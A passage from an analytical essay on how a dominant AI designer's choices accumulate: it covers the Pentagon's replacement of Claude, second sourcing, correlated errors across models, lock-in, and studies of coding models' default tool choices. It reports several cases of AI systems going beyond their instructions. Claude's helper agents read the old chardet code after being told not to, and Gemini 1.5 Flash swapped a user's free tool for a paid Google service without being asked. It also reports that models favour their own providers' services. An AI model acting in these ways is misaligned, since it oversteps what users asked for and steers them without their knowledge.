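Many users didn't want to switch. Some delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, and others prepared to return to it in case the dispute ended. Officials and contractors debated whether to move quickly to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it later. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting on an agreement before the deadline. Being able to restore the old system makes a swap safer, but people who expect to restore it have little reason to rebuild their work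 around the replacement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude if it chose another supplier. The government also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, so the old system could run while staff prepared the new ones. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks, and the Pentagon brought in xAI as well.

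The Pentagon's move away from Claude was slow at first. On 17 March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the military operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

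The 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 11 October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude without affecting operations. The department was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alongside open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

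The removal therefore seems to have taken about seven months, although Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe it as a success, since Michael was defending the department's decision and Sankar's company sells Maven. Still, that is well under the 12 months at the low end of Saunders's estimate. Strong pressure from the top may have sped up the approvals. The estimate may also have been for approving a whole new system, while a new model inside an already approved system may have needed less approval.

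It is harder to tell whether users ended up with something as good. In March a contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the government's unclassified platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison shows how much a model's surroundings matter, but it is little help in judging which model is better.

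### What each layer cost

| Layer | Air Force drones, prepared | Claude at the Pentagon, unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| The AI software | A switch during a flight, with both packages already on board | Minutes |
| Connections to other systems | Weeks for each new aircraft, by Shield AI's estimate | More than a month before the transition in one set of operations could start |
| Approval | Smaller, because flight-safety software stays the same | 12 to 18 months by one estimate, though Maven moved within about six |
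| Workflows, agents and code | Little to replace, because the aircraft were prototypes | Parts of Maven to rebuild, and developers' own agents to replace |
| Users' habits | Crews had only begun to learn the software | New mistakes to recognise, and some tasks done by hand |
| Way back | Northrop's aircraft returned to its own software in flight | Some users kept the option of restoring Claude, which slowed the change |

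The Air Force's preparation clearly helped with the connections and should help with approval. It could do little for workflows and habits, because nobody had yet used the drones in daily operations. If one mission package flies for five years, crews will write tactics around its behaviour and maintenance staff will build tools that depend on its data formats. Replacing it could then be much more like replacing Claude, even with the same standard interface. Regular swap tests would limit this dependence, since a squadron that flies with a different package for a week every year would soon find out which of its routines rely on the usual one.

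The Pentagon's experience is encouraging for other buyers, but most would find a swap harder. The Pentagon could order thousands of people to change tools, several companies had comparable models available, and the supplier had offered to help. A grid operator has much less power over its suppliers and might find that nobody else makes a suitable controller.

The layer of workflows and code matters most for cumulative influence. Claude was an AI designer at the Pentagon as well as a component, because staff used Claude Code to write software. That software can keep running after Claude is gone, with all the free choices Claude made in it. Michael's 90% figure covered work that had moved to another model, so even 100% by that measure could leave much of Claude's code in place. To remove those choices too, the Pentagon would need to identify the code Claude had written and then put each piece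 through the same steps.

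## Keeping a second designer able to take over

The Pentagon could drop Claude within months because several other companies already sold comparable models. Suppose the grid operator has complete interface documents, the right to share them and a tested procedure for swapping controllers, but the designers of its other 80 controllers have left the business because the AI's were cheaper. If a serious flaw then turns up in the AI's controllers, the operator has the right to replace them but no other supplier to buy from. A newcomer would have to learn how grid batteries behave, design a controller and get it approved, and the approval alone could take a year.

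A second source is another designer or maker that a buyer keeps capable of supplying an equivalent component. Someone has to pay for this deliberately, because each order that goes to the cheapest designer makes the others less likely to be available when the operator needs them.

### Second sources in practice

When IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for its first personal computer, released in 1981, it insisted on a second manufacturer. To win IBM's business, Intel accepted competition on its own product. It signed a ten-year agreement to exchange designs with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in 1982, and AMD made the 8088 and a successor, the 80286. By the mid-1980s, so much software ran only on Intel's processors that Intel no longer needed to accept this competition, and it refused to give AMD the design of the 80386. AMD began arbitration in 1987 and largely won in 1992, but meanwhile it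 had to develop its own version of the chip, which it didn't start selling until 1991. For more than five years, almost every computer maker that wanted a 386 had to buy it from Intel.

To limit a designer's influence, a buyer needs a second design as well as a second factory. AMD's early chips were copies of Intel's designs. They protected IBM against events such as a fire at an Intel factory and helped to keep prices down, but they also reproduced every free choice that Intel's engineers had made. A company that made licensed copies of the AI's battery controllers would also copy the 60-second delay.

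A second design costs much more. In the late 1970s the US Air Force was having trouble with the Pratt & Whitney engines in its F-15 and F-16 fighters, so it paid General Electric to develop a rival. In 1984 it gave General Electric three-quarters of the next year's order. Later F-16s had an engine bay that could take either engine, but the General Electric engine needed more air, so the Air Force bought aircraft with larger intakes for it. An F-16 built for one engine has generally kept that engine.

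Congress tried to repeat this with the F-35 by funding an alternative engine from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. The Pentagon had wanted to cancel the engine for years and did so in 2011, after spending about $3 billion. It estimated that finishing the engine would cost almost as much again. Supporters expected savings from competition to recover the money over several decades, but those savings were disputed, and the cost appeared in every annual budget.

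Ordinary purchasing rules can also eliminate a second source. Suppose each battery controller design costs $4 million to develop and approve. The AI's supplier spreads this over 320 units, or $12,500 each, while a second designer with 80 units has to charge $50,000 each. A purchasing manager who compares the two quotes sees the $37,500 difference and stops buying from the second designer. But spread across all 400 units in the fleet, the second design adds only $10,000 per unit.

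### What a second alternative is worth

In *Design Rules*, Baldwin and Clark value an alternative design as an option, because the buyer may install it but doesn't have to. Suppose the installed component scores 0, and an alternative's score follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 units. Half the alternatives would score lower than the installed component, and the buyer would ignore those. The value of the option is therefore the expected score of the best design available.

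With one alternative, there are two designs to choose from. Because the scores are symmetric around 0, the better design's score is on average as far above 0 as the worse one's is below it, so the expected best score is half the average gap between them. The average gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the difference between the scores (the exact factor is √(2/π)). Here the average gap is 8.0 units, so the alternative is worth 4.0 units.

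With a second alternative, there are three designs and three gaps, one between each pair. The two smaller gaps add up to the largest, so the largest is half the sum of all three. The expected best score is half the largest gap, or a quarter of the sum.

The gap between the two alternatives depends on how alike they are. If *r* is the correlation between their scores, the standard deviation of their difference is 10 × √(2(1 − *r*)).

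| Two alternatives | Average gap from the installed design | Average gap between the alternatives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 8.0 each | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Correlated (*r* = 0.8) | 8.0 each | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Identical (*r* = 1) | 8.0 each | 0 | 4.0 |

A second design adds 2.8 units if it is independent of the first, but only 1.3 if the two are correlated at 0.8. If developing and testing the second design costs the equivalent of 2 units, the buyer should pay for it only if it is independent. A third independent design would add another 2.1 units.

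The calculation assumes that alternatives are on average as good as the installed component. But a designer may well be dominant because its designs are better. If alternatives are on average 5 units worse, a single alternative is worth 2.0 instead of 4.0.

However, the score measures only performance. A controller that performs exactly as well as the AI's but waits 45 seconds adds nothing to the score, even though installing it at half the sites would halve the 1,600-megawatt jump. The formula therefore undervalues a different design for a buyer worried about cumulative influence, if the design really is different.

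### Mistakes that different designers share

Designers who work separately can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Engineers hoped to get independent designs through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities. Without discussing it with the others, each programmer wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce.

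Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 AI models working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. The programs had 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The ratio of actual to expected shared failures is lower than the one for human programmers, but it doesn't show that the AI programs were more independent, because one very poor version greatly raises the number expected by chance.

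At least two programs written in the same language failed together on 419 inputs, and this number was the same for Python, Rust and Pascal. There were only 429 shared failures altogether, so these must be almost entirely the same inputs. The programs had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

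Voting still reduced failures, with groups of three programs failing on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two better programs can outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. A second designer therefore protects well against one designer's unusual mistakes, but poorly against mistakes that the task makes likely for any designer.

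In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference.

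The overlap was worse on boundary cases, such as the largest allowed input. This is a problem for the grid operator, which needs its controllers most during rare disturbances. However, many of the models were small or already old, and the problem set excluded very easy and very hard problems, so the percentages may not hold for the best current models.

It is unclear whether better models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem for a buyer, whose obvious second source is the next-best model. Nogueira and colleagues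 found the opposite for code, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but the two studies measured different things. Errors in the official answers could also explain part of the agreement in the first study, since two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how a buyer can benefit from several designers that make the same mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so the correct answer was nearly always available to anyone who could recognise it. Baldwin and Clark's calculation likewise assumes that the buyer can tell which design is best. A buyer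 may therefore gain more by spending on a good test suite than on a fourth or fifth designer.

A buyer can also try to choose a second designer unlike the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to measure how alike models are. If two models' answers shrink much further when compressed together than separately, the answers share patterns. Tieman and Markou repeated the comparison with each answer's bytes shuffled, to remove the effect of the models using the same characters.

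Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by compressing their answers. The least similar pairs had about half as much overlap in their errors, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs. The errors came from ten benchmarks unrelated to the compressed answers. Comparing the answers by meaning did not separate the pairs in this way. The link between compression and shared errors is fairly weak, so an operator could use compression to help draw up a shortlist but would still need to test the candidates on a battery controller.

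### Free choices that different designers share

The recharging delay has no single correct value, so research on mistakes covers it only partly. Creative writing is a closer comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found one dominant comparison and many rare ones, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also object to the similarity score that *Artificial Hivemind* uses to detect convergence. Between 20% and 32% of the answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above its threshold, apparently because both answers responded to the same request.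 Some real similarity remains, since pairs in the original data passed the threshold two to three times as often. Neither study collected answers from people, who also compare time to a river, so the results don't show that AI systems are more uniform than human writers.

But the river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers, and that much similarity matters whether or not people answer the same way. If 15 AI systems specified a 60-second delay as often as these models mentioned the river, about 320 of the operator's 400 batteries would still start charging together. The jump would be about as large as with one dominant designer.

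Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, but in the programming study, different instructions barely affected which tests the programs failed. An operator can probably use instructions to vary a free choice it knows about, such as the delay, but it can't expect them to remove shared mistakes.

AI systems may also pick up habits from one another. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of another model, its teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for the effects of this training in customer-service tasks. For example, every model has to use the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but some take the optional step of looking up the booking first. The researchers counted how often 18 models made the same optional choices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

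In its reasoning mode, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot matched 82.6% of these choices, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and 71.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. In a controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues also found that distillation moved a model's tool habits towards its teacher's and away from those of an unrelated model. These results don't prove that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's output. Without its reasoning mode, Kimi-K2 matched only 70.2% of the choices, so the reasoning setting mattered about as much as the difference between companies.

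A buyer should ask a second designer which models' output its AI was trained on. Training on the output of several models may not help much because, as *Artificial Hivemind* points out, those models may already give similar answers.

### Rebuilding a component with AI

AI makes second designers far cheaper, though it may also make them less independent. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, comes from the hosting company Vercel and is awkward to run on some other companies' servers. Cloudflare, which also hosts websites, had tried and failed to write its own version. In February 2026, one of its engineering managers tried again with Claude. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the job took less than a week and about $1,100 in model fees, not counting the manager's own time. The result, vinext, covered 94% of Next.js's public interface, and a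 government design team was already using it for a live website.

Faulkner credits the model's ability to handle such a large program, but also three things that existed before the project began. Next.js had extensive documentation and thousands of tests, some of which Cloudflare copied, and a tool called Vite already did much of the difficult work. Claude could check its code against the tests at every step. Few industrial components come with similar documents and tests, so a buyer who wants a cheap rebuild of a battery controller has to get them first.

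Although vinext passed the tests, it was not safe to use. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 problems that the security company's AI tool found and a person confirmed, four of them critical. The worst could give one visitor another's login session. The tests missed this problem because they sent only one request at a time.

Another problem came from an implicit interface. When a request contains login details, Next.js does not give the stored response to other visitors, but neither its documentation nor its tests mentioned this rule, and vinext did not follow it. Hacktron sells this kind of examination, but Vercel's security team independently found some of the same problems. Cloudflare fixed the reported issues. The $1,100 doesn't include the cost of finding and fixing such problems, which is part of the cost of a replacement.

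The rewrite of chardet, also in early 2026, was similarly quick. Chardet is a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, and programmers download it more than 130 million times a month. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, rebuilt it with Claude in five days. According to Blanchard in *chardet rewrite controversy*, the new version is 41 times as fast and more accurate on the project's tests. The features that keep it compatible with older versions had bugs that took weeks to fix. As with vinext, most of the component was finished in days, but the undocumented parts took longer.

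The rewrite also started a dispute about copyright. The old chardet was under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Blanchard released the rewrite under the much looser MIT licence. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes the argument that followed over whether a maintainer can use AI to change a licence against the original author's wishes. Chardet's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

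Phoenix Technologies avoided this problem in the 1980s by using programmers who had never seen IBM's code. Claude had learned from chardet's code in training and could describe much of its structure from memory, although with errors. Blanchard told it not to look at the old code, but made exceptions for a few files. After the new detection engine was finished, Claude's helper agents read the old version's main file without being asked. A plagiarism checker nevertheless found at most 1.3% similarity between the last old version and the new one.

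Legal opinion is divided. The Free Software Foundation, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), argues that a model trained on the code it is rewriting can't produce a clean copy. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis for requiring that licence on the new version. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* says that the legal principle hasn't changed but the cost has, since accepting a licence used to be cheaper than rewriting the code. Blanchard notes that no court has yet ruled on a rewrite made with AI.

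A second designer rebuilding an industrial controller whose code is secret should have less to worry about, because its AI is unlikely to have seen that code. That may not be true if the second designer uses the same AI that designed the original.

### When the same AI does the rebuilding

People had written most of Next.js and the old chardet, but Claude wrote almost all of their replacements. Cheap replacement therefore spread one AI system's free choices to software where it had previously made few or none. With chardet this happened quickly, because Blanchard kept the library's name and many users received the new version with their next update.

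Suppose the operator gives its interface documents to a rival company, and the rival's engineers use the same AI that designed the first 320 controllers. The operator gains a second supplier and can bargain over the price. But unless the requirements set the delay, the AI will probably choose 60 seconds again. The operator could replace 200 controllers and still have 1,600 megawatts return in one second.

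The same AI would probably also interpret "percentage of charge" as it did the first time, so the rebuild would not reveal that gap in the interface document.

A rebuild by the same AI can still fix a choice that the operator has already noticed. If the new requirements say that every controller must accept an assigned delay, the same AI can add that feature at 320 sites as easily as any other designer could. A rebuild also protects the operator if the original supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices. To protect itself against choices that nobody has noticed, the operator needs a designer that makes different choices. It therefore has to ask which AI each bidder uses, because four companies may submit bids designed by the same one.

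### How much to keep ready

An operator can keep a standing second source, place occasional trial orders, or store the design with an escrow agent. For the battery controllers, the choice might look like this:

| | Standing second source | Trial orders | Escrowed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is ready | An approved controller in daily use | A designer who has recently built and tested one | Documents, tests and recordings |
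| Time to replace the AI's controllers | Weeks to months | Several months | A year or more |
| Main cost | A higher price on a share of every order | A small project every year or two | Storage and regular checks |
| Likely reason for failure | Managers stop paying the higher price | The designer loses interest in small orders | The files lack something that nobody wrote down |

A second source for software doesn't need a large factory, because copying an approved program to 320 compatible controllers costs very little. Most of the expense comes from keeping the program approved and up to date. AI can reduce the design cost, which makes a standing second source more affordable than it was for fighter engines, but it can't shorten a three-month trial on a live grid.

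Trial orders cost less because they can be small. The operator might buy only ten controllers every two years. It should install these controllers, because a designer who delivers only a report never discovers the faults that appear in use. The order also has to be worth the designer's time. If it isn't, the designer may assign beginners to it or hand the whole job to the dominant AI.

Escrow is the cheapest option, and AI has made it more useful, since an AI could turn a good set of files into a working draft in days. The files have to include the reasons behind the design, because Lee and colleagues warn that AI models, even as they improve, can't recover knowledge that engineers never wrote down. The operator can check its escrowed files once a year by asking a different AI to build the component from them and running the acceptance tests. For a software module this may cost only a few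 thousand dollars, and each failure shows what is missing while the original designer can still supply it.

The choice should depend on how long the grid could manage without the component and how many copies come from one designer. The grid-response module justifies a standing source, because a flaw in it could affect 320 sites during the same disturbance. Trial orders are probably enough for the battery-care module, since the operator can charge the batteries more gently while it waits for a replacement. The software that draws the controller's status screen can go into escrow.

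If the operator chooses a standing source, it should set the second designer's share of orders before asking for bids. Otherwise the dominant designer's lower price will give the operator a good reason to reduce that share at every renewal, until no second designer is left.

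## How an AI designer's default choices become standards

The grid operator can reserve a fifth of its orders for a second designer and still find that every bid uses the message format the AI chose for the first 320 controllers. No rule requires the format, but bidders use it because most of the operator's equipment already does, and each new controller gives the next bidder slightly more reason to use it. Economists showed in the 1980s how such a process can settle on one design more or less by chance. A dominant AI designer can speed it up because its default choices lead many separate buyers to the same design.

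### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled buyers who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time, and that one of them prefers controller design A to design B by 10 units. The designs use different message formats. Each earlier sale of a design adds 0.1 units to its value, because more equipment works with it and more engineers know how to repair it. If *a* and *b* are the numbers sold so far, the buyer compares:

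- value of A = 10 + 0.1 × *a*
- value of B = 0.1 × *b*

Once B leads by more than 100 sales, 0.1 × (*b* − *a*) exceeds 10, and B is worth more even to buyers who like A better. They then choose B too, so the lead keeps growing. Economists also call this lock-in, though here the term describes a whole market rather than one buyer's dependence on a supplier.

Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with every sale. A subsidy of just over 1 unit would bring this buyer back to A when B leads by 110, but it would take more than 20 units when B leads by 300.

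A technology can become the standard without being better than its rivals. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars are introduced with no rule about which side of the road to use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, every driver uses it, and nobody could have predicted which side it would be.

In the basic model, half the buyers prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. B's lead rises and falls like a tally of coin tosses, and with the numbers above it takes about 10,000 sales on average before either design gets more than 100 ahead. If 60% of buyers instead leave the choice to one AI that always picks B, while the rest still split evenly, B's lead grows by 0.6 per sale on average. It then passes 100 after about 170 sales, even if the AI has no good reason for picking B.

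Arthur's early version also assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody promotes either one. That assumption fails if the company that trains the AI also sells one of the options.

### What a shared interface changes

Compatible interfaces remove much of this trap. If designs A and B use the same message format, equipment that works with one also works with the other, so a sale of either adds 0.1 units to both:

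- value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (*a* + *b*)
- value of B = 0.1 × (*a* + *b*)

The difference stays at 10 however many controllers B has sold, and the buyer can keep choosing A. Online file storage works roughly like this. Many programs store files with Amazon's S3 service, and rivals such as Cloudflare accept commands written for S3, so customers can switch providers without rewriting much code.

Competing designs that use the same interface usually share only part of the benefit. Engineers who have repaired 300 of the AI's controllers, for example, will still be quicker at repairing the next one. If 0.08 of the 0.1 units of benefit from each sale comes from the shared format and 0.02 is specific to the design, a buyer who prefers A will choose B only once B leads by more than 500 sales, rather than 100.

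Sites can still become locked into the format. Suppose that all 400 controllers use it and somebody invents a better one, worth 10 units more to every site. The first site to change would gain 10 units but lose the 40 it gets from matching the others, so it doesn't change, even though all the sites would be better off if they moved together. Cloudflare's customers can leave Amazon but still use the commands Amazon designed. Similarly, a railway can replace all its locomotives with another maker's and still have the same gauge. *Path Dependence* gives railway gauge as an older example of lock-in, since a gauge is worth more to a railway the more of its neighbours use it.

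AI may also weaken this kind of lock-in. If an AI system can write a reliable translator between two formats in an afternoon, buyers gain less from choosing the same format as their neighbours. If that benefit were 0.01 units per sale, B would need a lead of 1,000 sales to win over the same buyer. But a translator can't help with behaviour that nobody has documented, such as an implicit interface.

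### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes developed for typewriters in the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it won because offices bought the layout most typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, which August Dvorak had patented in 1936, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

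Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. The Navy had not compared similar groups of typists, and Dvorak himself was probably involved in the tests. In a 1956 government study, typists who retrained on the new layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. They also pointed out that a company with a large typing pool could have retrained its own staff without waiting for anyone else. It is odd that so few companies did this if retraining really recovered its cost in ten days.

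Their criticism of the evidence that QWERTY was worse is convincing, although summaries such as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still present it as an inferior winner. But nobody disputes that QWERTY lasted, even as manufacturers replaced the typebars, the ribbon and finally the whole typewriter. Computer users can now switch to Dvorak's layout in a settings menu, and hardly anyone does. A default that persists across many systems adds to its designer's cumulative influence, even if it was a good choice.

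### Whether AI models choose their own provider's services

An AI model that writes software often has to pick an outside service, for example to store files or turn speech into text. Several companies that train these models also sell such services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, VIBENCH, to measure whether a model chooses its own company's services more often than other models choose them.

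The benchmark has 20 scenarios, each with comparable services from several providers. A typical request is for Python code that publishes a batch of messages through an unspecified outside service. Catal and colleagues tested ten models connected to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership. They also tested three control models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, with no known connection to these providers.

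The controls are necessary because a model might choose Google often simply because Google's service is popular or well documented. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, used Google's services in 47.0% of its single answers. The three control models did so in 28.2% on average, so Catal and colleagues count only the difference of 18.8 percentage points as bias. They also had seven of the ten models work as agents, each building a set of ten files:

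| Model | Provider | Bias in single answers (points) | Bias in agent work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |

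In single answers, six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, and two had a significant bias against it. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Google's services in 44.7% of its answers and Amazon's in 11.8%. In agent work, all seven models tested, which did not include Nova-2 Lite, favoured their own provider.

There are only three controls, and they differ from one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias in single answers would be 13 points if measured against Mistral's model alone and 28 points against xAI's alone. All the models tested are also well behind current ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

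Catal and colleagues then looked at whether an early choice carried over into later work. Four of the agent's ten files did separate jobs, such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content, and could easily have used a different provider. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the provider choices in those four files. The figure for GPT-5.4 Mini was 79.3%.

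These percentages probably overstate the carry-over, because they have no control baseline and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google most of the time anyway. Staying with one provider also makes some sense, since the customer needs only one account and gets one bill. Still, carry-over means the first choice in a project can settle several others that nobody has considered yet.

Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias. In single answers, it changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias from +30.9 points to −3.5 but raised Nova Pro's from +4.9 to +16.8. In agent work, the order of the list had a large effect. In an additional test, several of the models chose their own provider 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. When the list left it out, they chose it 0.7% of the time, although they were free to use unlisted services. Whoever writes the list therefore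 has considerable influence over which provider the models choose.

Catal and colleagues warn against inferring intent from these findings, because they measured which services appeared in the code, not why. A company may have more of its own documentation in its training data. The effect on customers is the same whether or not the imbalance is deliberate, but the remedy would differ, because a company can correct an accidental imbalance once someone points it out.

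### Concentration and popularity

A model's choices can be very concentrated even when its developer has nothing to gain from them. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 30 kinds of programming task. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if the code uses every service provider equally and approaches 1 if it uses only one provider. The median was 0.80. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its answers.

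The models' choices only partly matched market share. For cloud hosting, Amazon appeared in just over 30% of the code, close to its market share of 32%, but Microsoft appeared in only 2% of the code despite having 23% of the market.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models existing code to debug, translate or extend. In 2.0% of 571,057 answers, the model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's without being asked. In the case that prompted the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash was supposed to fix a bug and instead replaced a free speech-recognition tool with a paid Google service. Replacements were most common in debugging and translation, and rare (0.3%) when the model only added tests or features. In a small study, 87% of participants didn't notice such a replacement. Even at this low rate, a company that accepts thousands of AI-written changes a month would get quite a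 few replacements.

Models also tend to choose well-established software libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight older models 525 Python tasks, and each model used fewer than 40 different libraries. The models often used NumPy, a numerical library, when the reference solution did not. They used the data library pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative whose following is growing faster. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) found a similar preference in six models, whose chosen libraries had a median age of almost eight years.

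Asking a model about its preferences is a poor way to discover them. Twist and colleagues had models rank programming languages for five projects where speed or control over memory mattered. A model's top-ranked language was the one it then used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40, though the models seldom recommended it for these projects.

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, suggest how AI could make popular programming languages and frameworks even more popular. They tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% on the first attempt in Python but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, which have far less public code to learn from. Coding tools also built working applications with popular frameworks in one to three attempts, but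 with less common frameworks they often needed more than five or never succeeded. Programmers who rely on AI therefore have a reason to choose what is already popular, which adds to the public code that future models learn from. In Arthur's terms, each adoption makes a technology more valuable, partly because AI gets better at using it.

Gu and colleagues measured the success rates but inferred the rest of the loop; they didn't observe anyone changing programming language because of AI. Their results also suggest that better models may narrow the gap for moderately popular languages. Qwen3-Turbo solved 37.0% of the problems in Python and 2.2% in Rust, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.8% and 71.2%. A new interface standard would start with no public code, though its developers could include its documentation with each request to the AI.

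### What Claude Code picks when nobody specifies

Amplifying, a company that sells private benchmarks to makers of software tools, tested what a coding agent chooses when the prompt doesn't name a product. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts, using three versions of Claude and four small starter projects. A typical prompt just asked what database to use. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the answers.

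In some categories, Claude Code nearly always chose the same product. It chose GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94% of these answers, and Stripe for payments in 91%. In 12% of all identifiable choices, it wrote the feature itself instead of choosing a product.

Amplifying has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents decide which tools succeed. Claude Code also extracted the choices from its own answers, which could introduce errors. But the company's results are mixed, and the later ones complicate the idea that an AI's preference becomes a standard.

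In June 2026 the company repeated the test with two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 20.5%. The most common choice changed in six of the 19 categories compared. The February tests had already shown a sharp change between versions. To connect a web application to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the Prisma library 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always chose its rival, Drizzle.

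Agents from different companies also favor different tools. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in 12 categories, and their most common choices differed in five. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of answers about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), while Claude Code never put it first. Claude Code recommended Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63% of answers about tools for running JavaScript, compared with 13% for Codex. The Bun figures come from only 30 answers per agent, and Amplifying notes that differences in documentation or training data could produce the same gaps.

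### Why a preference may not become a standard

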